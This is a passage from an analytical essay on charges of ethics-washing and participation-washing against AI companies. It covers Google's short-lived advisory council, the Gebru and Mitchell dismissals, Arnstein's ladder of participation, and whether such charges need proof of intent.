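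Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Universities and charities joined later. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bail law. The law expanded the use of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use these tools at all. The draft statement treated the tools' faults as technical problems that better data could solve.

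The four objected and urged Ito to take the Media Lab out of the Partnership. One of them wrote in an email that universities and non-profits had no power in it and that their membership only made it look legitimate. Ito partly agreed, telling a hedge-fund chairman that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in.

The staff did add a sentence to the final version saying that many experts believed nobody should be jailed on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this was a meek concession, and an easy one, since none of the big companies in the Partnership sold risk-scoring tools.

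In January 2019 Ochigame attended a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. By his account, both men said the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though their original intentions had been nobler. In a message before the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman wanted the group to be more than whitewash and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

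This evidence is unusually good because it includes private messages from people near the centre of the effort. But it suggests gradual drift more than a plan. Two founders of AI ethics programmes apparently saw their work turn into something they disliked and carried on anyway, which resembles what Frimpong calls ethics suppression.

Ochigame's larger claim, that a corporate lobby conjured up the whole field, goes beyond what he observed. He acknowledged that researchers had published on fair algorithms before 2016 and that some of the funded work was useful. The money also came less directly from the companies than the argument suggests. Most of the $27 million fund that Ito helped to run came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, and Ochigame himself had argued in 2018 that it gave the Media Lab enough independence to leave the Partnership. (Omidyar also funds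 The Intercept, as the article discloses, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board.)

Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment and Microsoft declined to comment, so their version of the private conversations is missing. Green cites two other scholars of technology, Lilly Irani and Ruha Benjamin, who had similar misgivings. Benjamin noted that many of her colleagues did not call their work "ethical AI".

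### Google's nine-day council

People now associate ethics-washing first with ethics boards largely because of an episode at Google, which happened in the same few weeks as the row over the EU guidelines.

Google had published a set of AI Principles in June 2018. On 26 March 2019 Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced a group of outsiders to advise on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. Kent Walker was Google's president of global affairs. The council had eight members:

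- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studied privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had long worked on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, the philosopher from the EU expert group
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of a company working on automation for the energy and defence industries
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank
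- De Kai, a researcher in language processing

They were to meet four times in 2019, beginning in April, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

Acquisti withdrew within days, saying that this was not the right forum for him. More than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because they considered some of her past statements hostile to transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google added a note to the announcement, saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and would end. The council had lasted nine days and had not yet met.

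Three days later, an Associated Press story on the affair, O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns* (2019), introduced newspaper readers to a trend that "Wagner calls 'ethics-washing'". Wagner told the reporters it was "basically an attempt to pretend like you're doing ethical things" to avoid regulation. This was harsher and easier to quote than his chapter, in which governments and companies could slip into the practice out of confusion.

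The council was shut down because of who was on it, but critics of ethics-washing were worried about its lack of power. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* asked experts what had gone wrong, and several said the council would have been too weak whoever sat on it. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, said such a group must have the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought four meetings a year could hardly change the course of research or product development. The philosopher Evan Selinger said Google could interpret its AI Principles flexibly enough to avoid giving up any long-term plan for growth.

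Jake Metcalf, who studied technology ethics at the institute Data & Society, traced the problem to two meanings of "ethics." The word can mean the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as running a tool to detect bias, or it can mean judging whether a product should exist. He said companies welcome the first but are terrified of the second.

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, recommended that Google pay communities to review its products. Like Wagner, she saw participation as a remedy. Her call for payment anticipated one of the complaints that critics would soon make about participation.

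It is hard to judge whether the council was ethics-washing. It was certainly a display, and Google would have benefited from the members' reputations, but the council ended before anyone could compare its advice with Google's decisions. There is also not much of a case that Google overstated the council's power, because Walker said only that members would offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", which accurately describes an advisory panel. Critics could fairly object to the council's design, on the grounds that an advisory panel was not enough.

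Some people who knew the plans or the industry rejected the charge. Bryson, who had intended to stay on the council, said, "I just don't think Google is that stupid". She suggested companies worry about liability and want to show they have tried to build products properly. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called company ethics efforts a positive step, but said that a chief executive ultimately decides which advice to follow and that it was too early to judge them.

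The dispute over the council's membership was partly about its power. Unlike a board that can veto products, one that can only advise offers the company mainly its members' names, so an objection to one member is an objection to most of what the board provides. Google's employees had more influence than the council was ever likely to have. They had already pushed the company into dropping a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and now they had ended the council too.

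The episode became a standard example partly because it came between Metzinger's slides and his article, and partly because it was easy to describe. Published principles are vague, and outsiders rarely see how a company applies them, but Google's council had a list of members, a schedule and an end date. Critics had less information about earlier boards. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, for example, but did not disclose who was on it. Public Seminar (2024) argues that publishing the names on such a board could build public confidence even where its powers are limited or unknown, though Google's experience in 2019 suggests that publishing them can also reduce it.

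### The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

Google also employed its own ethics researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, and in 2020 they worked with outside colleagues on a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy the models use and the prejudices the models absorb from their training text. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

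Gebru set out conditions for staying, and in December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation. She said it had fired her, and that she had also angered managers by criticising the company's record on hiring minorities. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. In February 2021 it dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

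This case supports the critics better than the advisory council does. The Ethical AI team had existed for years and done real work, and its leaders lost their jobs after a dispute over research on a technology that mattered greatly to Google's business. A company that shows off its critical researchers and then stops them from publishing criticism gives the false impression that they are independent.

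But the case is limited as evidence. The two sides disagree about why both women left, and their dispute was about a paper, so it shows little about how often the team had changed a product. If Google had wanted its ethics team purely for show, publicly pushing out its two best-known members would have made little sense. The departures made many observers doubt that company ethics programmes were real at all.

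### Company ethics bodies in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have since cut back the bodies they set up in those years. Public Seminar notes that in 2023 Microsoft disbanded AI ethics groups it had created in 2017, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Selinger had expected Google to interpret its AI Principles flexibly, but in February 2025 Google rewrote them, removing the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

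Companies still appoint advisory councils. In October 2025, after growing concern about how chatbots affect people in distress, OpenAI appointed eight outside experts to a council on well-being and AI. The company said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The council therefore has no more power than the one Google planned, but it would be hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding this.

Companies that have granted stronger powers have tended to do so in the name of safety. In September 2024 OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board of directors could delay the release of a model. Such a committee is closer to what Gregory had asked for, though it consists of the company's own directors and might not use this power. OpenAI's use of the word "safety" fits the pattern that Wilfley and colleagues found on its website.

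Research on people who do ethics work in technology companies suggests why a title alone changes little. Wilfley and colleagues cite interviews and fieldwork in which "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at these companies, turned ethics into process management. In other studies, AI practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had taken responsibility away from them. Frimpong's comparison of four large companies suggests something similar. Outsiders still have little means of counting how often any of these four has dropped or changed a product because its ethics staff objected.

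The term "ethics-washing" has been more successful than the ethics boards. Harcourt (2026) wrote in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that most people are now familiar with it, though this is probably truer of his colleagues at Oxford than of the general public. The term has also met resistance, beginning with Bietti (2020), who thought that some critics had started to dismiss ethics altogether, as she wrote in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

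Critics now apply the charge to governments and research funders as well as companies. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, describe cases in which such bodies invited scholars to advise on the ethics of technology, but the engagement was superficial or even manipulative. They add that the ethicists involved may be unable to tell. An adviser sees the questions the organisation sends and the reply it chooses to give, but may never learn what happened to the product.

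## Where does the charge of participation-washing come from?

Sloane and colleagues brought the word "participation-washing" to AI researchers in July 2020, about two years after Chris Marsden spoke of "ethics-washing" in Cambridge. Sociologists, city planners and critics of foreign aid had complained since the 1940s about organisations that invite outsiders to take part but keep the decisions to themselves.

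### Selznick on co-optation

In 1949 the American sociologist Philip Selznick published a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor part of the South. The agency was proud of working through local people instead of giving orders from Washington. Selznick thought this policy also protected the agency from its opponents, and he called the method co-optation. He defined it as absorbing "new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert "threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

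Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders seats, titles and duties, which makes it look legitimate and spreads the work, but it keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it makes real concessions, often quietly, to people strong enough to harm it. The agency gave local farmers' associations seats and duties, but it gave real influence to the state agricultural colleges and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' lobby. They used it to turn the agency against some of its own early plans, including public ownership of wide strips of land around the reservoirs.

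Later critics of participation have mostly thought of groups like the farmers' associations. They can learn just as much from the Farm Bureau's role, which suggests looking for influence outside the official list of participants.

### Arnstein's ladder

Most later writers measure participation with the scale in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which *Citizenwashing* (Martins, Hafen and colleagues, 2024) still called the academic baseline. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods in American cities. She thought euphemisms such as "citizen involvement" had obscured the public debate, so she bluntly defined citizen participation as citizen power.

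Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups, with the most powerful citizens at the top:

| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme and manage it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
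| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents sit on boards and give advice, but officials decide whether to take it |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials announce their plans and provide no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them |
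| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support |

Arnstein wrote that on the bottom rung, officials turn participation into a "public relations vehicle". She described a neighbourhood council whose members sign a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year and proudly tell their neighbours that they took part. After the centre opens, they discover that it only refers people to the existing agencies across town, which now refuse to see anyone without a referral slip. Arnstein named no city and called the story "almost typical", so it may be a composite.

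Her account of New Haven, Connecticut, is better documented. Officials there called a large meeting about a Model Cities grant after they had already written the proposal. When the crowd turned hostile, the organisers asked for a show of hands on each part of the plan, starting with whether people favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Residents were so suspicious afterwards that they demanded control of the programme, and largely got it. A corporation they had founded received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats on the board.

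New Haven's residents gained more power than most. Of the first 75 cities in the programme, only about 15 shared power with residents to any significant degree. In all but one of those, the city gave way to angry demands. Arnstein concluded that people with power normally have to be made to give it up. If she was right, a company that volunteers to consult the public is unlikely to offer more than the middle rungs.

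Arnstein put consultation among the forms of tokenism because nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. The questions can also distort the answers. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, known as tot-lots. But most of them did not know what else was available, and they guessed that a small request was more likely to succeed. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

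Yet one of her own examples shows consultation working. Planners in Denver knew that local storekeepers overcharged residents, and assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The residents had changed the plan without any formal power. The ladder classifies cases by who has the right to decide, which is easier to establish than who influenced the decision, so a critic who knows only the rung can misjudge a case like Denver.

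The ladder also doesn't account for whether officials describe a process honestly. An official who says a hearing is advisory is on the same rung as one who calls the same hearing shared decision-making, though only the second is open to a charge of participation-washing. Arnstein did write that an "alarmingly significant" number of cities had set up citizens' policy boards with little or no authority over policy, and she called these boards totally misnamed. That complaint is the closest thing in her article to the modern charge.

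Arnstein also acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the poor nor the powerful are a single bloc. A city might hire poor residents because it needs their skills or because it wants to keep them quiet, so the same practice can belong on any rung. Some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them, a cruder form of what Selznick called co-optation.

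Arnstein illustrated her argument with a poster that French students made in the spring of 1968. It conjugates the verb "to participate": *je participe, tu participes, il participe, nous participons, vous participez*. The last line, however, is *ils profitent*, "they profit", instead of "they participate". Participation was also an official slogan that spring, and on 24 May President Charles de Gaulle proposed a referendum on more participation in universities and workplaces. Birhane and colleagues open their history of participation with the same lines. They credit the poster to the Atelier Populaire, a workshop that students had set up in Paris, and identify a copy in London's Victoria and Albert Museum.

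The joke contains two complaints: the people who take part have no power over the result, and somebody else gains from their effort. Arnstein read it as the first, but her article also has evidence for the second. Residents of heavily surveyed neighbourhoods had begun to ask for a fee for answering questions. One woman said that nothing ever came of the questions, "except the surveyer gets $3 an hour", while her own washing went undone. Most residents on planning committees did not know that they could claim for babysitting and travel. In Philadelphia, where residents had won a partnership, their organisation paid its leaders $7 a meeting. Arnstein treated pay as something that helps people use power, and did not make it a separate rung on her ladder.

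### Pateman on pseudo-participation

A year after Arnstein's article, the British political theorist Carole Pateman published *Participation and Democratic Theory*, which is partly about workplaces. She described managers who made a decision and then led a friendly discussion so that employees would accept it. The employees could ask questions and felt involved. Pateman called this pseudo-participation, a term she took from the political scientist Sidney Verba.

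She contrasted it with partial participation, in which workers influence a decision but management makes the final decision, and full participation, in which everyone has equal power over the outcome.

Pateman and Arnstein would judge some cases differently. A committee that can only advise is tokenism for Arnstein, however often officials follow its advice. Pateman would call it partial participation if the advice makes a difference, and pseudo-participation if the decision came first. The difference matters for companies that consult the public and keep the final decision, as OpenAI did. Pateman's test seems fairer to them, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can place a committee on Arnstein's ladder by reading its terms of reference, whereas for Pateman's test an outsider has to find out whether managers had made up their minds before they asked.

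### Participation in foreign aid

By the 1990s, large aid agencies, including the World Bank, had adopted participation as official policy. Their staff asked villagers to draw maps, rank their needs and discuss projects in groups. In 2001, Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari edited a book of essays on the results, *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, and later writers took up the phrase.

They used "tyranny" to mean an illegitimate or unjust use of power, and they suspected three forms of it. Outside facilitators might override legitimate local ways of making decisions. Group discussion might strengthen the people who already dominated the village. And participatory methods might displace others that would have worked better.

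One contributor, the anthropologist David Mosse, had worked on a farming project in western India. He found that villagers learned what the project could deliver and asked for that, and staff then recorded the requests as local needs. The mothers who asked for playgrounds had reasoned in much the same way. Mosse's account, though, doesn't depend on anyone being cynical, because the project staff believed in participation and the villagers were being sensible.

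The book also focused on a problem that Arnstein had mentioned only as a caution. Power that an agency hands to "the community" may go to its richest or loudest members. A company that consults a community organisation can run into the same problem, since the organisation's leaders may not speak for everyone it represents.

Other development scholars thought the critique went too far. In 2004 Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan answered with a collection, *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?*, which argued that participation could still change people's lives when it was part of a wider political struggle. Arnstein had seen something similar in New Haven, where residents got power by organising and demanding it.

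### The workshop paper of July 2020

The International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop called "Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning" in July 2020. The organisers wanted "more democratic, cooperative, and participatory" systems. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano called this an honourable goal and submitted a paper warning against "participation-washing".

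Sloane and colleagues said they had seen the same impulse elsewhere. In their examples, foreign aid agencies manufactured the consent of the communities they were supposed to help, companies held "co-creation" sessions with users to collect product ideas, and city planners ran consultations that made unjust plans look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues then sorted participation in machine learning into three forms.

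Participation as work covers everyone whose activity helps build or improve a system. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers used to train and test image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people took the pictures and put them online. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then labelled them. Birhane and colleagues report that the collection had roughly 14 million images, labelled by more than 49,000 people in 167 countries.

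Other people do this work without noticing. Drivers who use Google Maps supply the movement data behind its traffic predictions. Anyone who picks out photographs in a reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell humans from bots, is classifying images. Some apps advertised as using AI to read paper receipts relied on people to type them out. Sloane and colleagues also count the nurses who fit a new device into a hospital's routine, and the staff who calm customers when a chatbot fails.

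In participation as consultation, experts ask selected people for their views in a short project, such as a planning workshop, a hackathon or an online call for ideas. These projects rarely grow into lasting partnerships, because partnerships are expensive and companies want to protect their intellectual property. The experts often don't know how to find the right people or run a useful discussion. When a city requires a workshop before approving a building, the developer has a reason to hold one even if nobody intends to listen.

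Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits everyone in it, especially people whom designers usually ignore. It includes research that community members help direct, and outright resistance. For example, a residents' association at the Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn fought the landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrances.

### The argument about scale

The paper's central argument is about money. A technology company makes large profits when its product "scales", meaning the company can sell to many more customers without its costs rising in proportion. Machine learning is attractive for this reason, because a model trained on one set of data can in principle work in places its developers have never seen.

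Consulting people in each new place costs more than selling the same product there. Suppose a company builds a tool for one hospital and consults the nurses and patients there, whose advice improves the first version. It then sells the tool to two hundred other hospitals. Investors expect each new sale to cost little, so the company consults no one at these hospitals, although people there work differently. The tool makes mistakes that its new users have to correct or live with. They are now doing unpaid work on a product that the company may still advertise as designed with nurses and patients.

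Sloane and colleagues conclude that a company which wants both growth and real partnership has to budget for participation again in each new setting. They give no figures, and their argument is stronger where settings differ a good deal, as hospitals do, than for a product like a spelling checker, whose users may differ little. A company can also consult cheaply on a large scale, as OpenAI did with its ranking exercise, by giving participants everywhere much the same task. But it then loses the local knowledge that made the nurses worth asking.

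The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Companies should recognise participation as work. Besides asking for consent and offering pay, they could put a banner on Google Maps explaining how it uses people's movements, provide an alternative to reCAPTCHA, and stop penalising users who refuse to write reviews.
- They should design each consultation for its own setting, and check that they are asking the right people the right questions.
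- They should describe participation as justice only when it is genuine and long-term. Using the language without the practice leads to "corporate co-optation".

Sloane and colleagues also propose a public database of participation projects that failed, covering architecture and other fields as well as AI.

The last recommendation conflicts with their earlier claims that design justice in a company is almost an oxymoron and that it appears impossible to build machine-learning products that are genuinely just. If that is so, any company that claims to practise participation as justice is participation-washing, whatever evidence it offers. The 2022 version of the paper is a little milder. It limits the remark to "corporate environments" and calls their logic "often oppressive" rather than oppressive.

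Sloane and colleagues allege extraction and, in places, overstatement, but hardly ever cynicism. They compare participation-washing to the fashion for "ethical AI", which they describe as a smokescreen "despite good intentions".

### Was the word new?

Sloane and colleagues put "participation-washing" in quotation marks and cited no source for it. Sloane used the term again in an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, which soon appeared on the Indian news site ETV Bharat as *Participation-washing could be the next dangerous fad in machine learning* (2020). A month later, a technology blogger quoted the article in Eponymous Pickle's *Participation Washing* (2020) and said the term was new to them.

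This makes the July paper the most likely source of the term in AI research, but it doesn't prove that nobody had used it before. Similar words were already in use. Martins and colleagues trace "citizenwashing" in France to a dispute over candidate lists for local elections that Le Monde reported on in February 2020. They also mention "civicwashing" and "democracywashing". Someone writing about town planning or foreign aid could easily have coined "participation-washing" earlier without any AI researcher noticing.

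### Google and DeepMind researchers on co-optation

The next influential treatment came from inside the industry. Six of the seven people who wrote *Power to the People?* in 2022 worked at Google or DeepMind, and the first author, Abeba Birhane, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Birhane and colleagues favoured more participation in AI, but much of their paper is about how it goes wrong.

The oldest example Birhane and colleagues give is the British Empire. They say that colonial projects claimed legitimacy "under the veneer of participation". In the 1920s, colonial officials in Africa governed through local chiefs, so people received the empire's orders from rulers they already recognised. The arrangement was useful to the British because the chiefs did take part in government.

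A second danger is that companies can exploit work produced through genuine participation. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, builds translation tools for African languages that large companies had neglected. Its members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. One project produced 46 benchmarks, standard tests for comparing translation systems, and covered translation from English into 39 languages. On Arnstein's ladder, this is close to citizen control. But a company with more data and computing power could use the published results to build a commercial product and give nothing back. Birhane and colleagues fear that such companies would then become the accepted authorities on African languages.

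Selznick described an organisation that absorbs people to protect itself. The company in this example does something slightly different, because it absorbs people's work and never has to meet them. A critic who alleges "co-optation" should say which of the two has happened, because a seat on the board might help people whose voices a company has used, but it would not return data the company has already taken.

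In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech-recognition tools. They refused to share the recordings with outside companies and wrote rules requiring any technology made from them to primarily benefit Māori people. Refusing protected them better than a seat on another organization's committee could have. They could refuse because they held the recordings, whereas most people whose photographs or writing end up in a training set do not hold the data.

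Birhane and colleagues also examined Google's Data Cards Playbook, a set of group exercises for documenting datasets. They found that it gave participants fixed roles and clear tasks, with little or no opportunity to question what a system was for. A dataset could be well documented and still be used in a system for tracking refugees.

Readers have reason to be cautious because of who employed the researchers. Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the second leader of its Ethical AI team to go, less than two years earlier, so it was fair to wonder how freely its staff could write. The paper warns about companies that profit from grassroots projects but names none of them. But the criticism of the Playbook was aimed at a Google product, and the paper also says that participation organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". A company trying to avoid regulation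 would not have wanted its researchers to write that, and critics can now quote it against Google.

### How the meaning changed

In 2020, "participation-washing" was mainly a complaint about work. Sloane and colleagues did not formally define the term, but they warned in their abstract of "possibly exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement", and most of their AI examples are people who supply data or labour. The standfirst of Sloane's magazine article, as Eponymous Pickle quotes it, referred to people who participate "without recognition or pay".

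The other meaning was present from the start, because the sham consultations that the paper borrowed from foreign aid and city planning are about influence. Only the emphasis has changed since then, as later writers' explanations of the word show.

In 2022, Birhane and colleagues defined participation-washing in terms of mislabelled, weak or predetermined participation, and did not include unpaid labour. They also thought that participation should not be confused with labour, and that people participate only if they know they are doing so. By this standard, someone who solves a reCAPTCHA to get into an email account is not participating.

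Sloane and colleagues published a revised version of their paper at the same conference, in October 2022, and took the opposite side. They admitted that people do not usually think of data work as participation, but wanted to call it that to draw attention to how little power the workers have and what developers owe them. The revised version adds a case from Google. After critics complained that facial-recognition systems worked badly on darker skin, the company sent contractors into the streets to collect pictures of people from minority groups, offering nominal rewards for signing a consent form. Sloane and colleagues wrote that people in such efforts often get partial or deceptive information, and that some are too poor to refuse the money. The consent and payment they had recommended in 2020 were evidently not enough by themselves.

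Birhane and colleagues have the stronger argument about the word "washing". Washing requires making a show of participation, and Google does not advertise reCAPTCHA as a way of giving the public a voice. Taking people's labour without telling them may be worse than holding an empty consultation, but the ordinary word for it is exploitation. Sloane and colleagues are right that the labour matters, and the charge of participation-washing applies when a company describes the unpaid work as community involvement.

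By 2025 the emphasis had moved to power. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) use "participation-washing" for inviting people "without real decision-making power or follow-through". They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers for AI. On the lowest tier, people are merely consumers who may fill in a survey. One tier up, companies collect some feedback but keep control of the training data and the model's behaviour. Mushkani and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers usually just inform the public or, at best, consult it.

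A likely reason for the change is that companies had started consulting the public. In 2020 few AI developers were asking the public how a model should behave, so critics had little to accuse them of except their use of data and labour. Once companies held consultations, critics applied the existing term to the ones that changed nothing.

The newer meaning is close to what Arnstein called tokenism. Mushkani and colleagues treat the two as the same, but it seems better to distinguish them. They acknowledge that in medicine or criminal justice, legal and technical requirements may limit how much the public can decide. A hospital that explains those limits and asks patients for advice gives them a token role, but it is not participation-washing.

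Environmental campaigners use "citizenwashing" in much the same way. Two of the cases in Martins and colleagues show how much the charge depends on what the organisers promised. In 2023 Portugal's environment agency held a consultation on a lithium mine at Covas do Barroso. It gave local people ten days to read thousands of pages, and extended the deadline after protests. Of 912 responses, 909 were negative, but the agency approved the project with conditions. The first deadline was shorter than EU law allows, which is a good reason to doubt the agency's good faith. The number of negative responses is weaker evidence of bad faith, since people who oppose a mine are the most likely to write in, and the agency had not promised to follow the majority.

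In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate change "without filter". The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot to resemble the population, proposed 149 measures in 2020. Macron then vetoed three, and the resulting law included only about 10% of the proposals in full. The citizens rated the government's response at 3.3 out of 10. By September 2022, however, the government had carried out 67% of the proposals at least in part. The convention had far more influence than the consultation in Portugal, but the charge of overstatement fits it better because Macron had promised so much.

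The older meaning is still in use. Bondre, writing for the Munich institute that Facebook funded, describes "participant washing" as presenting various forms of labour as community engagement. This definition keeps the complaint about work and adds an element of public display that was often missing from the 2020 paper.

The Partnership on AI, the industry-founded body that Rodrigo Ochigame criticised, has also adopted the broad view of participation. Its *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* defines participation as any direct or indirect contribution to building or running an AI system. The Partnership cites Sloane and colleagues and, like them, concludes that people should be able to refuse and should be offered pay. But under this definition, anyone whose photograph is in a training set is a participant, so a company that consulted nobody could truthfully say that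 millions of people had participated in its product.

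## How does a charge of cynicism differ from a charge of overstatement?

A charge of cynicism applies only when a company lies about its ethics. A charge of overstatement also applies when the company believes its own misleading claim, because the charge concerns the difference between what the company said and what happened. Critics often shift between the two charges, partly because published definitions of ethics-washing differ on whether it has to be deliberate.

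### Which definitions require intent

Ben Wagner made both kinds of criticism when he spoke to O'Brien and Lerman about Google's advisory council. He called ethics-washing an attempt to pretend, which is a charge of cynicism because nobody can pretend without knowing it. He also said that an ethics board achieves little without an institutional framework to hold the company to account. This second criticism is about how companies set up boards, so it would be just as true if everyone at Google had meant well.

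Liz O'Sullivan went from a charge of overstatement to one of cynicism in a single sentence. She had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on the Pentagon drone project that Google dropped. She told the same reporters that when a large company sets up oversight with no authority to restrain it, "it seems like they're doing it for the press of it all". An outsider can check whether a board has authority by reading its terms of reference, but can only guess at the motive. The guess may be a good one, but a company might also withhold authority because its lawyers advised it to, or because nobody thought about it.

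Luciano Floridi offered a more careful definition later in 2019. He described "ethics bluewashing" as making unsubstantiated or misleading claims about the ethics of digital technology, or taking superficial measures, in order to appear more ethical than one is. A company could make such claims or take such measures out of carelessness, but the definition also requires a purpose. A company can hardly aim to look better than it is without some idea of how good it is. If its managers sincerely believe that a powerless board works well, they are trying to look exactly as ethical as they think they are, so Floridi's definition doesn't cover them.

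However, his remedies fit those managers rather well. He recommended openness about what companies actually do, and education for the public, executives and advisory councils. He also thought bad practice often came from misjudgement. Education helps people who don't know their measures are superficial, but it would do little to stop a company that already knows.

Floridi treated the use of ethics to delay or weaken legislation as a separate malpractice, which he called "ethics lobbying". Much of what Wagner and Thomas Metzinger meant by ethics-washing is ethics lobbying by his definition.

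Seele and Schultz also require a deliberate strategy, whereas Wilfley and colleagues ask only whether ethics works as a binding constraint. The drawback of leaving out motive is that an ethics board that failed despite everyone's efforts gets the same label as one that managers designed to fail. Critics also have to decide how much constraint is enough, since no company lives up to its principles all the time.

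The word "ethics-washing" makes the two charges harder to separate. *After greenwashing* (Bowen, 2014) notes that the Oxford dictionary derives "greenwash" partly from "whitewash", which it explains as a deliberate attempt to conceal unpleasant facts. Readers will probably take "ethics-washing" as an accusation of lying, even if the critic has defined the term without one. Bowen finds it understandable that people assume intent, because activists need someone to blame and scholars who study business decisions need someone who made a decision. It seems better to use "ethics-washing" for the gap between display and conduct, and to allege bad faith separately when there is evidence for it.

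### How a hollow display can arise without a liar

The classic explanation comes from two American sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They asked why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes that seem to have little effect on the work. The usual answer was that a formal structure coordinates what people do. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations also adopt structures because society regards them as proper. They called the beliefs behind these structures "myths", meaning that people assume the structures are useful without checking each case.

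A company with a safety department and no-smoking signs is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. Economic forecasts reassure investors even when nobody inside the company reads or believes them. Such structures give an organisation legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival.

They also get in the way. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them costs time. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out, and found a flaw in each:

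- An organisation can refuse to adopt the expected structure, but it then loses the support that the structure would have brought.
- It can follow the rules rigidly and shut out the outside world, but people inside and outside soon find that they cannot get things done.
- It can cynically admit that the structure doesn't suit the work, but this destroys the legitimacy it wanted.
- It can promise reform, but it thereby concedes that the present structure is defective.

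The more stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the structure visible but lets the work go on separately. Managers hand tasks to professionals and don't check the work too closely. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, in one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, define their job as treating patients and try to ignore how many they cure. The arrangement survives because people assume everybody else is doing their job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". Accreditors, trustees and government agencies make the same assumption, so they don't inspect much either.

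An ethics board could become hollow even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a company sets one up because its rivals have them and investors have begun to ask. Nobody specifies which products the board must see. The engineers assume the board will speak up if it is worried, and the board assumes the engineers will bring it anything serious. The press office assumes both are right and describes the board as a safeguard, but the board never changes a product.

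Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes. But their theory doesn't show that any particular person or organisation is acting in good faith. A manager who pays for forecasts that nobody believes may be cynical. An organisation that avoids inspection out of habit also looks the same from outside as one with something to hide.

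Meyer and Rowan argued for their theory with illustrations, mostly from schools, hospitals and government, so applying it to AI companies is an analogy. It probably fits some parts of these companies better than others. Customers can judge how well a chatbot writes computer code, which puts the people who build it under pressure to deliver. Meyer and Rowan would expect what a company shows the public to diverge from what it does in ethics review, which hardly anyone outside the company can judge.

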